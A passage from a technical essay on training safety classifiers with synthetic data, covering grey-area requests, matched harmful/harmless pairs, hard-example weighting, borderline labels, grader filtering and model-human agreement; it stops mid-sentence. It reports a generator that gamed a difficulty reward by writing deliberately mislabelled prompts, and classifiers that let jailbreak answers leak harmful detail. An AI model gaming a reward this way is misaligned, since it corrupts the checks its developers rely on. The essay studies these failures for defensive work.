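In a simplified example, each request has a position on a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for text that points more strongly to a violation. The training set has clear allow dialogues from 0 to 3, clear block dialogues from 7 to 10, and nothing in between. After training, the classifier blocks everything above some line. Lines at 3.1, 5 and 6.9 all label every training dialogue correctly, so the data doesn't determine where between 3 and 7 the line falls.

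Adding dialogues from the grey band can fix the line, depending on their labels:

| Grey-area dialogues in the training data | Where the line falls |
|---|---|
| None | Anywhere from 3 to 7 |
| All labelled block | Near 3 |
| All labelled allow | Near 7 |
| Labelled by coin toss | Anywhere from 3 to 7 |
| Each labelled by one randomly chosen reader | Near 5, at a threshold of 0.5 |

Labelling grey-area requests at random does no more to fix the classifier's line than leaving them unlabelled, because about half of the requests will fall on the wrong side for their labels wherever the line is. A classifier that outputs the probability that a request should be blocked learns to score all grey-area requests at about 0.5. A threshold of 0.45 then blocks nearly all of them and a threshold of 0.55 allows nearly all of them, so a small threshold change made for some other reason could reverse how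 the classifier treats the whole grey area.

Labels from real readers carry more information. Suppose the share who would block rises steadily from 0 at position 3 to 1 at position 7. With enough examples, the classifier learns that share as its score:

score = (position − 3) / 4

A threshold of 0.5 puts the line at 5, and a threshold of 0.75 puts it at 6. The developer can now move the line gradually.

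A synthetic pipeline chooses each dialogue's label before generating the text. Because it asks for equal numbers of block and allow dialogues, the intended label is close to random when the generator accidentally produces a grey-area dialogue. If a filter then removes every dialogue whose label the grader disputes, the only grey-area dialogues left are those whose labels match the grader's judgment. The classifier would learn to draw the line where the grader does, although nobody decided that it should.

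### What the position of the line costs

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 20,000 are grey, and 95% of the grey ones are legitimate. If legitimate and harmful requests are spread evenly across the band, the possible lines have these effects on the grey-area requests:

| Line | Blocked in total | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 |
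| 4 | 15,000 | 14,250 | 750 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| 6 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a test set without grey-area requests, all five lines would get a perfect score.

Blocking the whole band refuses 19,000 people to stop 1,000 requests. Those refusals come to 1.9% of all traffic, five times the 0.38 percentage points by which Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised refusals on real traffic. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the two costs. If p is the share of grey-area requests that are harmful, blocking them pays off when

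p × (cost of missing a harmful request) > (1 − p) × (cost of refusing a legitimate one)

When p is 0.05, blocking is justified only if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. A developer may well accept that ratio for chemical weapons, but 19 mistaken refusals to prevent one miss seems like too many for questions about a relative's locked tablet.

In reality, harmful requests would probably be more common near the top of the band. A line at 6 would then stop more than 250 of them while refusing about the same number of legitimate users, so a line partway through the band would do better than this table suggests. But a developer can only choose such a line if the classifier has learned to rank requests within the band.

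### Leaving the grey area out

Martin and Roger tell their generator to produce only clear-cut cases. Sharma and colleagues left out one noisy set of borderline harmless examples and advise other developers to keep harmless queries away from the boundary, though they may not have tested this advice in a controlled experiment.

One reason to leave out grey-area requests is that about half of readers would disagree with any label. If 5% of a dataset is grey-area dialogues labelled at random, about 2.5% of its labels will contradict the line the developer eventually chooses. Clear cases are also easier to check, because a mismatch between the grader's label and the intended one usually indicates a real mistake.

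But when the training data omits grey-area requests, other factors determine where the classifier draws its line. One is the policy in its prompt, from which Martin and Roger left out the worked grey-area examples. Another is the model's earlier training, which already shaped what it treats as harmful. Martin and Roger's cybercrime classifier also flagged other kinds of harm, so a classifier can evidently block content that its training didn't cover. In that case, though, the training data lacked other subjects, rather than borderline cases between clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests.

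Martin and Roger don't measure how their classifiers treat grey-area requests. One way to find out would be to train the same model several times on the same data, each time in a different random order, then compare the resulting classifiers' scores on a few hundred grey-area requests. If the classifiers agree on clear cases but disagree on these, the training data doesn't determine where the line between block and allow falls.

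### Matched pairs

A developer can also narrow the gap by writing clear examples that are closer together. If the allow dialogues reached 4.5 and the block dialogues began at 5.5, the line would have to fall between those points. In the traffic example, the classifier would then block between 7,500 and 12,500 of the grey-area requests, instead of anywhere from none to all 20,000.

*HaloGuard 1.0*, published in July 2026, makes this its main method. For every harmful subcategory, its policies list "surface cues", which are words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and "benign confusions", which are the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to mistake for the harm. The entry for arson, for example, has "accelerant" and "ignition point" as cues, and its confusions include analysing a fire investigator's report and learning to light a campfire.

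The generator uses these lists to write a harmful request and a harmless twin in a single call. The twin keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but changes the purpose. For a subcategory on snooping, a pair might be "how can i read my flatmates inbox when shes out" and "how can i tell if my flatmate reads my inbox when im out". A classifier that relies on the words "flatmate" and "inbox" gives both requests the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

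Both requests in a pair imitate the length and tone of a real prompt, so neither sounds more artificial. The harmless one must contain no operational detail. Every harmful subcategory needs a harmless twin, and the program that assembles the data reports an error if one is missing. Both halves of a pair, along with all their translations and variants, go into the same part of the dataset. Otherwise, the classifier could be trained on a harmful request and tested on its harmless twin, and a good score might show only that it recognized the topic.

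The finished dataset contains more harmless text than harmful:

| Type of request | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless but close to a harmful topic | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Harmless and unrelated to any one policy | 216,137 | 17.2% |

Many of these records don't belong to a strict pair. The developers count 231,231 paired records in the pool they drew the release from.

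#### Where the idea comes from

HaloGuard's developers trace their pairs to two lines of work from 2020. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton studied documents that people had revised just enough to reverse the correct label. For example, a film review that calls the plot "slow and dull" might be changed to call it "slow and absorbing". Classifiers trained on the original documents failed on the revised ones, and vice versa. Gardner and colleagues generalized this into "contrast sets", groups of slightly altered test examples that show where a model's boundary lies around a particular case.

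HaloGuard departs from this tradition by writing the harmless request in each pair as a plausible request in its own right. It takes one of nine angles, such as law, history, statistics or journalism, and draws on four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or events. This makes it more realistic than a minimal edit, but the two requests now differ in more than purpose, which may weaken the pair. A classifier could learn that a mention of a statute or a government agency means "allow". The developers reduce this risk by adding educational and research pretexts to harmful requests too, but they don't report how often the nine angles appear on each side.

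#### What the results show

HaloGuard comes in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Its developers compared both with eight other open classifiers on seven sets of test prompts. The table gives F1 scores for the two HaloGuard models and the two other classifiers with the highest averages.

| Classifier | Parameters | Average of seven | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | WildGuard | Aegis |
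|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard | 4 billion | 92.1 | 87.4 | 84.5 | 96.2 | 88.0 |
| HaloGuard | 0.8 billion | 90.9 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 95.9 | 86.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.0 | 74.1 | 71.5 | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 86.2 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 91.4 |

These are strong results for such small models, but they don't isolate the effect of the pairs, because the developers report no version trained without them. HaloGuard also has a newer base model, data in 46 languages and many disguised versions of its prompts, and any of these could account for part of the lead. A fair test would retrain the model with the harmless twins replaced by the same number of other harmless requests.

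Some of the lead may also come from HaloGuard having seen similar phrasing before the test, because the generator imitated prompts from the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and both versions of Aegis. OpenAI Moderation isn't among the listed sources, so the larger model's 6.4-point lead there over NemoGuard, the best rival on that test, is more informative. The developers, at Astroware AI, ran the comparison on their own product, and an independent test would carry more weight.

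The published error rates for the larger model conflict, so it is unclear where that model draws its line. The smaller model blocks 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. For the larger model, one table gives 4.7% and 7.7%, and another gives 3.5% and 9.6%. The extra size therefore made the classifier stricter according to the first table, but slightly more permissive according to the second.

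Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about where to draw the line. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent mistakes against their own policies. They concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong in 731 cases and the classifier was wrong in 648, and they left 41 unresolved as ambiguous. Of the prompts labelled harmful that the classifier allowed, 77% were harmless under the developers' policies, such as "Tell me a joke about men". Only 3% of the prompts labelled harmless that it blocked were harmful under those policies.

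With the corrected labels, the smaller model's miss rate falls from 9.5% to 3.1%. The developers call the corrected scores conservative because they didn't review every mistake. But they reviewed only mistakes, so the corrections could only raise the scores. Prompts on which the classifier and the benchmark agreed might also be mislabeled under HaloGuard's policies.

The pairs didn't stop the classifier from overblocking in some languages. In the developers' multilingual test, the smaller model blocked 16.2% of harmless prompts in European languages and Hebrew, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indic languages, although the training data contained translated pairs for all three groups. The developers blame a shortage of harmful examples in the last two groups, but by their own figures harmful requests make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared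 with 26.7% for European languages and Hebrew and 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the classifier made far fewer such errors. Poor translations or a base model that is weaker in Indic and Southeast Asian languages seem at least as likely to be the cause.

Matched pairs alone also can't settle a grey-area request, because somebody has to decide which neighbouring requests are clear. For the former employee's work mailbox, a developer might label a search for unfinished client contracts "allow" and a search for messages about her health "block". The owner's search for contact with clients falls between the two, and whether the classifier blocks it depends on how it generalizes from those examples.

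### Giving hard cases more weight

Another approach is to find the examples closest to the classifier's own line and give them more weight in training. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They took about 127,000 labelled examples from existing datasets and had GPT-4o write reasoning that led to each label. After a first round of training on these, they had the classifier judge every example several times, with some randomness in its output, and counted an example as hard if some verdicts were right and others wrong.

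In a second round, the classifier learned to prefer one of its correct answers over one of its incorrect answers to the same hard example. Each example had a weight:

weight = 1 + (wrong verdicts − right verdicts, scaled to between −0.2 and 0.2)

The hard examples had weights from 0.8 to 1.2, so the hardest counted at most one and a half times as much as the easiest. To find a wider range of hard examples, the team also collected them from three other classifiers trained on different parts of the data.

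The second round raised the average F1 score by 1.0 point for the smallest of three models and by 0.7 for the other two. The smallest model's score for judging requests fell from 78.6 to 77.2, but gains on answers and refusals outweighed this drop. Liu and colleagues don't report a version with equal weights, so the small average gains may come entirely from the extra training on hard examples rather than the weighting.

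#### Hard for the model or hard for people

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020), an older study, gives better evidence that difficult examples are useful. It recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct label of each example after every pass through the training data, and called the average of these probabilities "confidence" and their standard deviation "variability". Probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7 over five passes give a confidence of 0.60 and a variability of 0.26, so the model's predictions keep changing. Probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10 give a confidence of 0.10 and a variability of 0.03, so the model is consistently wrong.

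They then trained new models on only a third of the data, selected in different ways. In one of their datasets, WinoGrande, each sentence has a blank, and the reader has to work out which of two people or things it refers to. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training data | Test from the same dataset | Separately collected test |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| A random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
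| The third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| The third with the lowest confidence | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| The third with the highest variability | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Training on the most variable third of the examples gave better results on the separately collected test than training on the full dataset. Training on the easiest third gave worse results than training on a random sample on both tests, so it's risky to train only on clear cases. But a model trained on only the most variable 17% of the data guessed at random, and replacing a tenth of that subset with easy examples solved the problem.

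This does not support training on grey-area requests. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared their measures with the agreement among human labellers on another dataset. Agreement was strongly related to confidence, and variability added little information beyond that. The examples people disagree on are therefore mostly those with low confidence, and this group also contains many labelling errors. Two of the researchers relabelled WinoGrande examples that a simple detector had picked out for their low confidence, and judged 67% of them mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of a sample of the other examples.

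The lowest-confidence third still did well on WinoGrande, probably because people had checked that dataset's labels carefully. The detector flagged only 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 examples. Difficult examples seem to help when their labels are reliable, but a grey-area request has no reliable label until the policy settles how to classify it. Giving it more weight before then mostly reinforces whichever label it happened to get.

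#### When difficulty becomes the goal

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried to keep the usefully hard training examples and discard the mistaken ones. They trained a small classifier, measured its error on each example, and dropped the 20% with the highest error as probable mistakes, a cutoff they chose by rule of thumb. They used the remaining examples with above-average error to train a generator, which wrote 10,000 new prompts for the classifier.

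They then also rewarded the generator for prompts that the classifier got wrong. The generator easily earned this reward by writing unsafe prompts when the label was "safe" and safe prompts when it was "unsafe". The classifier's correct answers counted as errors because the labels were false.

The table shows how this affected the classifier on ToxicChat. The right-hand column shows how well the scores rank unsafe prompts above safe ones, regardless of the threshold.

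| Stage | F1 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data only | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| With prompts from the generator trained on hard examples | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| After rewarding difficulty once | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| After rewarding difficulty twice | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The first change improved the ranking but lowered F1. Training on the hard examples apparently helped the classifier order the prompts more accurately but also shifted its scores, so the old threshold was in the wrong place. A new threshold might have recovered the lost F1. On three other tests, F1 rose by 2 to 3.5 points at this stage. After the second round of rewards, the ranking also got worse, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

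Liu and colleagues' method partly protects against false labels. It counts an example as hard only if the classifier's predictions sometimes match the label, so it drops examples where they never match. But a mislabeled example stays in, with close to the maximum weight, if seven out of eight predictions differ from its label.

### A third label

The datasets above label every example either safe or unsafe. Aegis, a safety dataset from Nvidia, has a third label, "Needs Caution", and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has "controversial". A third label marks an example as borderline without settling what to do with it, so two products with the same training data can treat borderline examples differently.

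Nvidia released two versions of its first Aegis classifier. The "defensive" version treats Needs Caution as harmful and the "permissive" version treats it as harmless. Liu and colleagues report F1 scores for both on six sets of requests, five of which are shown here with the average over all six:

| Test | Needs Caution counts as harmful | Needs Caution counts as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 77.7 | 70.5 |
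| WildGuard | 78.5 | 71.5 |
| Aegis | 84.8 | 82.9 |
| ToxicChat | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 67.5 | 74.7 |
| Average, weighted by size | 73.0 | 73.8 |

The averages are nearly equal, but they hide differences of about 7 points in opposite directions. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a classifier can't produce a false positive on it and the number of misses follows from the F1 score:

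share caught = F1 / (2 − F1)

The defensive version caught about 152 of the 239 prompts (0.777 / 1.223 = 64%), and the permissive version caught about 130 (54%). Treating borderline cases as harmless therefore let about 22 more harmful prompts through. The permissive version had higher F1 scores on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. It should flag fewer prompts overall, so its advantage presumably comes from fewer false positives, though F1 scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

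The better choice can differ even within one benchmark. On WildGuard, the defensive version led by 7 points for requests, but the permissive version led by about the same amount for answers, 56.4 to 49.1. This may be because many answers discuss a harmful subject only to refuse or warn, and a classifier that counts every borderline text as harmful will block them.

A third label also creates a second line, so readers who disagreed about "safe" and "unsafe" may now disagree about where "safe" ends and "controversial" begins. In the one-dimensional example, the disputed requests would cluster around 3 and 7 instead of spreading across the range between them. These disputes matter less if the third label leads to a mild response, such as a clarifying question or a check by a larger classifier. Sending borderline requests to people takes much more time. At two minutes each, the 20,000 grey-area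 requests would take 667 hours.

A developer could get a similar effect from an ordinary classifier by setting two thresholds and treating scores between them as borderline. But a score in that range may only reflect the classifier's difficulty in interpreting the text. A borderline label from people who read the policy and couldn't decide is better evidence that the request is grey, provided they didn't choose it to avoid a difficult decision. For synthetic data, readers or several graders would have to assign the label after the text is generated, because telling a generator to write a "controversial" request doesn't guarantee that readers will disagree about it. The gambler's reversed question that divided Mazza and Levi's judges would be a natural candidate for this label.

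### Judging the answer instead of the intent

Even when a request is grey, the answer is often easy to classify. If the assistant tells the IT manager to check the employment contract and local privacy law, get written approval, and limit the search to business messages, most readers would allow the answer. If it also explains how to hide the search from the firm's own records, most would block it. A classifier that judges the answer can treat the two cases differently without deciding what the IT manager intends.

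OpenAI applied this idea to the assistant itself in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Models had previously learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. Safe-completion training instead rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the policy, so the model can respond to a question with both honest and harmful uses by giving general information without detailed instructions. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5 and reported that it made the model more helpful, and safer on questions of this kind. The unsafe answers the model still gave tended to be less severe.

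The equivalent for a classifier's training data would be to pair each grey-area request with two answers, one within the policy and one outside it. Each request would then appear equally often under both labels, so the request alone couldn't predict the label. Sharma and colleagues already generate both kinds of answer, but Martin and Roger always match the answer to the request, so a classifier can't learn this distinction from their data.

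Judging answers instead of requests still leaves a grey area, because readers can disagree about how much detail is too much. Sharma and colleagues found that their own scoring guides for answers sometimes failed to separate general information from specific, usable instructions. The classifier may also stop an answer too late. In a test with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, they cut off each answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it, and 117 had already revealed harmful information.

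The approach works best when the harm depends on the amount of detail, as with chemistry, and helps much less when it depends on permission. An administrator follows the same steps to open a colleague's mailbox whether or not the firm has a right to read it. The answer alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the classifier has to rely on whatever the request reveals about who agreed to the search.

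## Checking that each dialogue has the right label

A synthetic dialogue can have two labels. The generator writes the dialogue to fit an intended label, and a model or a person then reads it and assigns a graded label. When the two differ, the developer has to decide whether to drop, rewrite or relabel the dialogue, or ask someone else.

### How the two labels come apart

Sometimes the generator writes the opposite of what the prompt requires. Mazza and Levi give an example for a customer service rule against disclosing the GPS coordinates of individual employees. The agent was supposed to obey the rule by giving coordinates only for general locations, but the generator had it list the coordinates of three technicians by name. Training on this dialogue with its intended label would teach a classifier to allow what the rule forbids.

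Other mismatches are harder to spot. A request meant to be blocked can turn out harmless, as when the generator is supposed to write a request about tracking a partner but produces "how do i find my phone when its on silent". An answer meant to be allowed can also include harmful information. For example, a woman asks how to tell whether anyone is reading her email, and the assistant adds an explanation of how an intruder would hide the traces. Her request should be allowed but the answer should be blocked, so the grader's label depends on whether it is based on the request or the answer.

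### The questions Martin and Roger's grader answers

Martin and Roger label a dialogue by whether the user is seeking help with causing harm, and they also prompt their cybercrime classifier to judge the request. But the grader must first decide whether the response violates the policy. The cybercrime policy consists mostly of rules about requests, so the grader has to infer what counts as a violation in a response.

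In the email example, the correct label under Martin and Roger's definition is allow, but the answer to the first question is yes, so a filter based on that question would drop the dialogue. Dropping it avoids a confusing training example, but the filter also removes dialogues in which a harmless question gets a harmful answer. Llama Guard's developers judged requests and answers separately because of such cases.

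The other five questions are about the user, but they leave gaps. For example, the policy blocks requests for pirated software, but someone who wants a cracked copy of a photo editor isn't breaking into an account, tricking anyone, disrupting systems or exposing personal data. Four of the five questions therefore don't apply, and the grader would have to catch the request through the first question or the one about legitimate intent.

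For chemical weapons, the dataset's definition of the label conflicts with the policy, which flags any conversation about making the listed chemicals, regardless of the user's aim. A grader that followed the policy literally could reject the history student's question about mustard gas, even though "allow" is the correct label under the dataset's definition. Martin and Roger describe grading both datasets with the same six questions, but most of the questions suit only cybercrime. Better questions for chemical weapons would cover the policy's subjects, such as acquiring a listed chemical or evading export controls, with a separate question about the user's aim.

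### What a filter removes along with the errors

Dropping every dialogue where the grader disagrees with the intended label removes many errors, but it also removes correctly labelled dialogues that the grader gets wrong. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) measured both effects on customer service conversations. They generated pairs of conversations in which an AI agent was told to do a bad, acceptable or good job on a criterion such as friendliness. Each pair's intended label was the conversation that should be better. Two small models checked each pair in turn, and the pair was kept only if both chose that conversation.

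Three people also judged each of 150 pairs from before the filtering. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Pairs | Intended label matches the human majority | Intended label contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 110 | 40 |
| Dropped by the first model | 14 | 22 |
| Dropped by the second model | 8 | 2 |
| Kept | 88 | 16 |

Filtering raised the share of correct labels from 73.3% to 84.6%, but it also removed a fifth of the correctly labelled pairs. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first model. The second removed four correctly labelled pairs for every mislabelled one.

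The filter also removed a larger share of the subtle cases. Across all attempts, 72% of the pairs contrasting good with bad service passed, compared with 57% for good and acceptable service and 52% for acceptable and bad. In a safety dataset, the equivalent losses would be well-disguised requests that should be blocked and alarming ones that should be allowed. Some of these losses are justified, because a generator is more likely to miss a small intended difference. The human judges' average confidence barely changed after filtering, from 1.49 to 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the remaining pairs weren't noticeably easier for people to judge. However, the sample was too small to detect a modest change.

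Chang and colleagues partly made up for the losses by regenerating each rejected pair up to twice. They ended up filling 96% of the planned places for the widest contrast and 84–88% for the narrower ones. A developer could also regenerate rejected block and allow dialogues, and track how many are kept in each scenario.

The rule for dropping examples can make the dataset worse. Ilin and colleagues had several models vote on each example. They dropped an example labelled safe only if the models confidently contradicted the label, but dropped one labelled unsafe whenever the models failed to recognize it as unsafe. This removes harmful examples that models tend to overlook, which are especially useful for training a classifier.

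Developers can instead send disputed examples to people. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, had three models from different companies label 32,460 conversations from existing safety datasets. The models agreed fully on 20,133, and human annotators decided the other 12,327. There were so many disputes partly because the models had to agree on the type of harm as well as on whether there was any, so a developer who needs only block or allow labels would probably have fewer. Nobody checked the unanimous labels, so any mistake that all three models made stayed in the data.

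### Revising hard cases through debate

Mazza and Levi's method, BARRED, tries to repair disputed examples before discarding them. It begins with a written rule and a few unlabelled examples. A model lists dimensions along which cases could vary, then specific values for each. For the GPS rule, one value is that the coordinates refer to a general location with no link to staff. Unlike Martin and Roger's personas, which vary who is asking, these dimensions vary the details that determine the label.

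The program picks a dimension, a value and a label at random. The generator then writes a matching example and gives its reasons for the label. The prompt calls for a challenging boundary case, whereas Martin and Roger ask for clear-cut ones.

Next, three copies of the model debate the label. One is an advocate that always defends the intended label. The other two are judges that give their own verdicts, one instructed to catch as many violations as possible and the other to apply the rule strictly. If either judge disagrees with the intended label, both read the other arguments and vote again. The example passes if both judges choose the intended label in the same round. Otherwise, the generator receives the objections and rewrites the example for the same label, until it passes or reaches the limit on attempts. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, plays every role.

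Both judges noticed the violation in the example with the technicians. In the revised version, the agent declines to share employees' locations and gives the coordinates of two service centers instead. The example now fits its label and still tests whether a classifier can distinguish a service center's location from an employee's.

Revision can also make a hard example easy, as it did with the gambler's questions about payouts, so a dataset can lose hard examples even if its size stays the same. Another example was meant to list typical symptoms without giving health advice. The generator described the symptoms of three kinds of eye infection, and the judges disagreed in both rounds. The revised answer named the three kinds but left out the symptoms, so it no longer tested the intended case.

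Mazza and Levi recorded 1,350 debates for a task about checking plans. If these produced the planned 1,000 training examples, about 350 debates (26%) ended in rejection. Martin and Roger's filter removed 13% of their dialogues, and the rate should be higher when dialogues are generated close to the boundary between block and allow.

The advocate defends its label whether or not it is correct, so it could persuade a judge to accept a wrong label. Mazza and Levi describe judges who changed their minds but don't report how often the change was an improvement. A person also verified every example in their synthetic test sets, which came from a similar process. They don't report what share of the labels this person corrected, which would have directly measured how well the process works.

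#### What the comparison shows

To measure the value of the debate, Mazza and Levi trained classifiers on data from three versions of the method. In the "self-revision" version, a single model criticized and rewrote its own examples. The figures are shares of correct answers:

| Check on the training data | Human-curated test | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| None | 0.58 | 0.65 |
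| Self-revision | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Without the debate, the classifiers did little better than guessing on the human-curated test. Mazza and Levi suggest that self-revision failed because a model without an opponent tends to reinforce its first judgment.

They don't say which task or model these figures are for. No pair of scores in their main results matches 0.85 and 0.99. The closest is 0.85 and 0.98, for a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B that they trained to recognize health advice. That model scored 0.60 on the human-curated test before they trained it, so if the figures are for this model, the unchecked data didn't help.

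The comparison supports checking labels, but it doesn't show that the check has to be a debate. It leaves out simpler checks, such as one grader that drops dialogues that don't match their labels, as in Martin and Roger's pipeline, or a vote between two judges. Either might have achieved much of the same improvement with less computation. Any check will also probably help less when the generator writes clear-cut cases, because fewer of its first attempts will have the wrong label.

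None of the study's four tasks involves dangerous misuse. Two are customer service rules about repeated messages and employees' locations, and the other two concern research plans and health advice. If a policy were about weapons, the models might refuse to write or debate the examples. Mazza and Levi work for Plurai, a guardrail company, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

### When the checkers share a blind spot

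Using one model to check another works best when they make different mistakes. Suppose a generator writes 10,000 dialogues, 1,000 of them with the wrong label, and the grader wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones. The result depends heavily on how many of the generator's mistakes the grader also makes:

| Wrong labels the grader accepts | Dialogues rejected | Wrong labels left | Share of kept dialogues with wrong labels |
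|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,400 | 50 | 0.6% |
| 40% | 1,050 | 400 | 4.5% |

The 40% is realistic for at least one setting, since 16 of the 40 wrong labels in Chang and colleagues' sample got past both models. Shared mistakes also reduce the number of rejections, so Martin and Roger's rejection rate of one in eight could reflect either a fairly reliable generator or a grader that makes similar mistakes.

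Adding graders from other companies helps less than one might expect. For *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose the better of two answers in 300 pairs from a safety dataset. On average, each agreed with the dataset's label 71% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models always err together. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

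equivalent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.60) ≈ 1.4

A majority vote of the three models was right only 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average single model. A larger group that included weaker open models was equivalent to about 3.1 independent judges, and its majority vote was right 71% of the time. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the dataset, because models that all answer correctly will seem to share an error if the reference label is wrong.

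*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found the same pattern in multiple-choice questions. When two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Martin and Roger's grader is an Anthropic model, so if their unnamed generator is too, the two could share more errors than usual.

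Still, a classifier trained on a model's generated examples can be more accurate than the model itself. When Mazza and Levi had GPT-5-mini classify the human-curated health examples directly, it was right 73% of the time. A smaller model trained on GPT-5-mini's debated examples reached 89%. On the other three tasks, the gain was at most two percentage points.

### How often models agree with people

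Several studies from 2026 compare models' safety labels with human ones. They mostly use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checked whether chatbot responses violated specific rules, and *Chain of Risk* (2026) checked whether models' final answers were unsafe. *IndicSafe* (2026) covers South Asian languages and reports separate results for clearly harmful instructions and ambiguous prompts. *AICompanionBench* (2026) contains conversations with AI companions, and *MHSafeEval* (2026) covers harm in counselling.

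| Material | Kappa, model and human | Kappa, human and human |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses and specific rules | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Models' final answers | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| South Asian languages, harmful instructions | 0.71 | Not given |
| South Asian languages, ambiguous prompts | 0.56 | Not given |
| Conversations with AI companions | 0.59 | Not given |
| Counselling | 0.33–0.39 | Not given |

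In the first two rows, models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, though the samples had only 90 and 80 items. Agreement is lower for ambiguous prompts, so a grader is probably least reliable near the boundary. The companion conversations were also difficult, because most came from a group that several models had already disagreed on.

The counselling result shows how percent agreement can mislead. The model and the experts agreed on 78–87% of items, but if both call 85% of items harmful, they will agree on 74.5% by chance. An observed agreement of 84% would then give a kappa of only 0.37.

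The same comparison works for Martin and Roger's intended labels and their grader's labels. If the filter removed exactly the dialogues where the two labels differed, the labels agreed on 87% of dialogues. With equal numbers of block and allow dialogues, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is about 0.75. That is close to the best results in the table, but Martin and Roger report no human check of the labels.

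### What human spot checks add

A person who reads a small random sample can find mistakes that the generator and the grader share. *DynaGuard* (2025), the source of Mazza and Levi's two customer service rules, checked 40 examples in each of four rounds and improved its prompt between rounds until people agreed with at least 90% of the labels. It then generated the full dataset and checked 743 training examples, of which 92.6% had the right label.

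Forty examples are enough to reveal a serious fault but not to measure a small error rate. If 36 of 40 labels are correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. With 743 examples, the range narrows to about 91–94%. DynaGuard also removed ambiguous policies between rounds, so part of the improvement may have come from easier examples.

A developer should have someone read a sample of both the kept and the rejected dialogues, to find wrong labels that the grader missed and correctly labeled dialogues that the filter rejected. That person should judge each dialogue before seeing its intended label or the grader's answers. The annotator for AICompanionBench first worked independently but later revised the labels using the models' predictions as a reference, so the final labels are not an independent test of those models.

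Reviewing only the cases where a model has low confidence would miss many errors. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared TikTok hate-speech classifiers trained on human labels with ones trained on labels from language models. One language model produced 25,000 labels for $29, and three of the four classifiers trained on them did better than when trained on $316 worth of human labels. But 11–30% of the errors made by classifiers trained on that model's labels had a confidence above 0.90, compared with 2–14% for those trained on human labels. For classifiers trained on a second model's labels, the range was 21–39%. All four language models in the study also flagged too much content about border control, so a majority vote among them wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

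The checks need repeating when the policy or the grader changes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which a labelling model and its prompt must first pass a test on examples labelled by policy experts. The developers later repeat the test with new examples to detect changes in the content, the policy or the model. A developer of synthetic dialogues could keep a set of expert-labelled examples and test each new grader on it before regenerating the data.

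## Testing the classifier on synthetic dialogues and on real traffic

The easiest way to test a classifier is on dialogues held back from its training data, but this can overstate how well it works. Suppose Martin and Roger picked a tenth of their 46,623 dialogues at random as a test set. Their generator wrote up to 15 dialogues in each reply, all with the same persona, scenario and case, and on average about 12 passed the filter. Almost every test dialogue would then closely resemble several in the training data, such as ones where the same IT manager asks about the same laptop, and the classifier could score well just by recognizing them.

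Holding out whole scenarios and personas would remove these related dialogues, but the two sets would still share the generator's phrasing and omissions. For example, if the generator never writes as an angry user, neither set contains one. The filter also removes dialogues that the grader marked as doubtful, so the test set contains few hard cases.

Suppose a classifier blocks 0.1% of the permitted dialogues in such a test. In use, 2% of permitted requests are of a kind that the generator never wrote, and the classifier blocks 20% of those. Its real false positive rate is then

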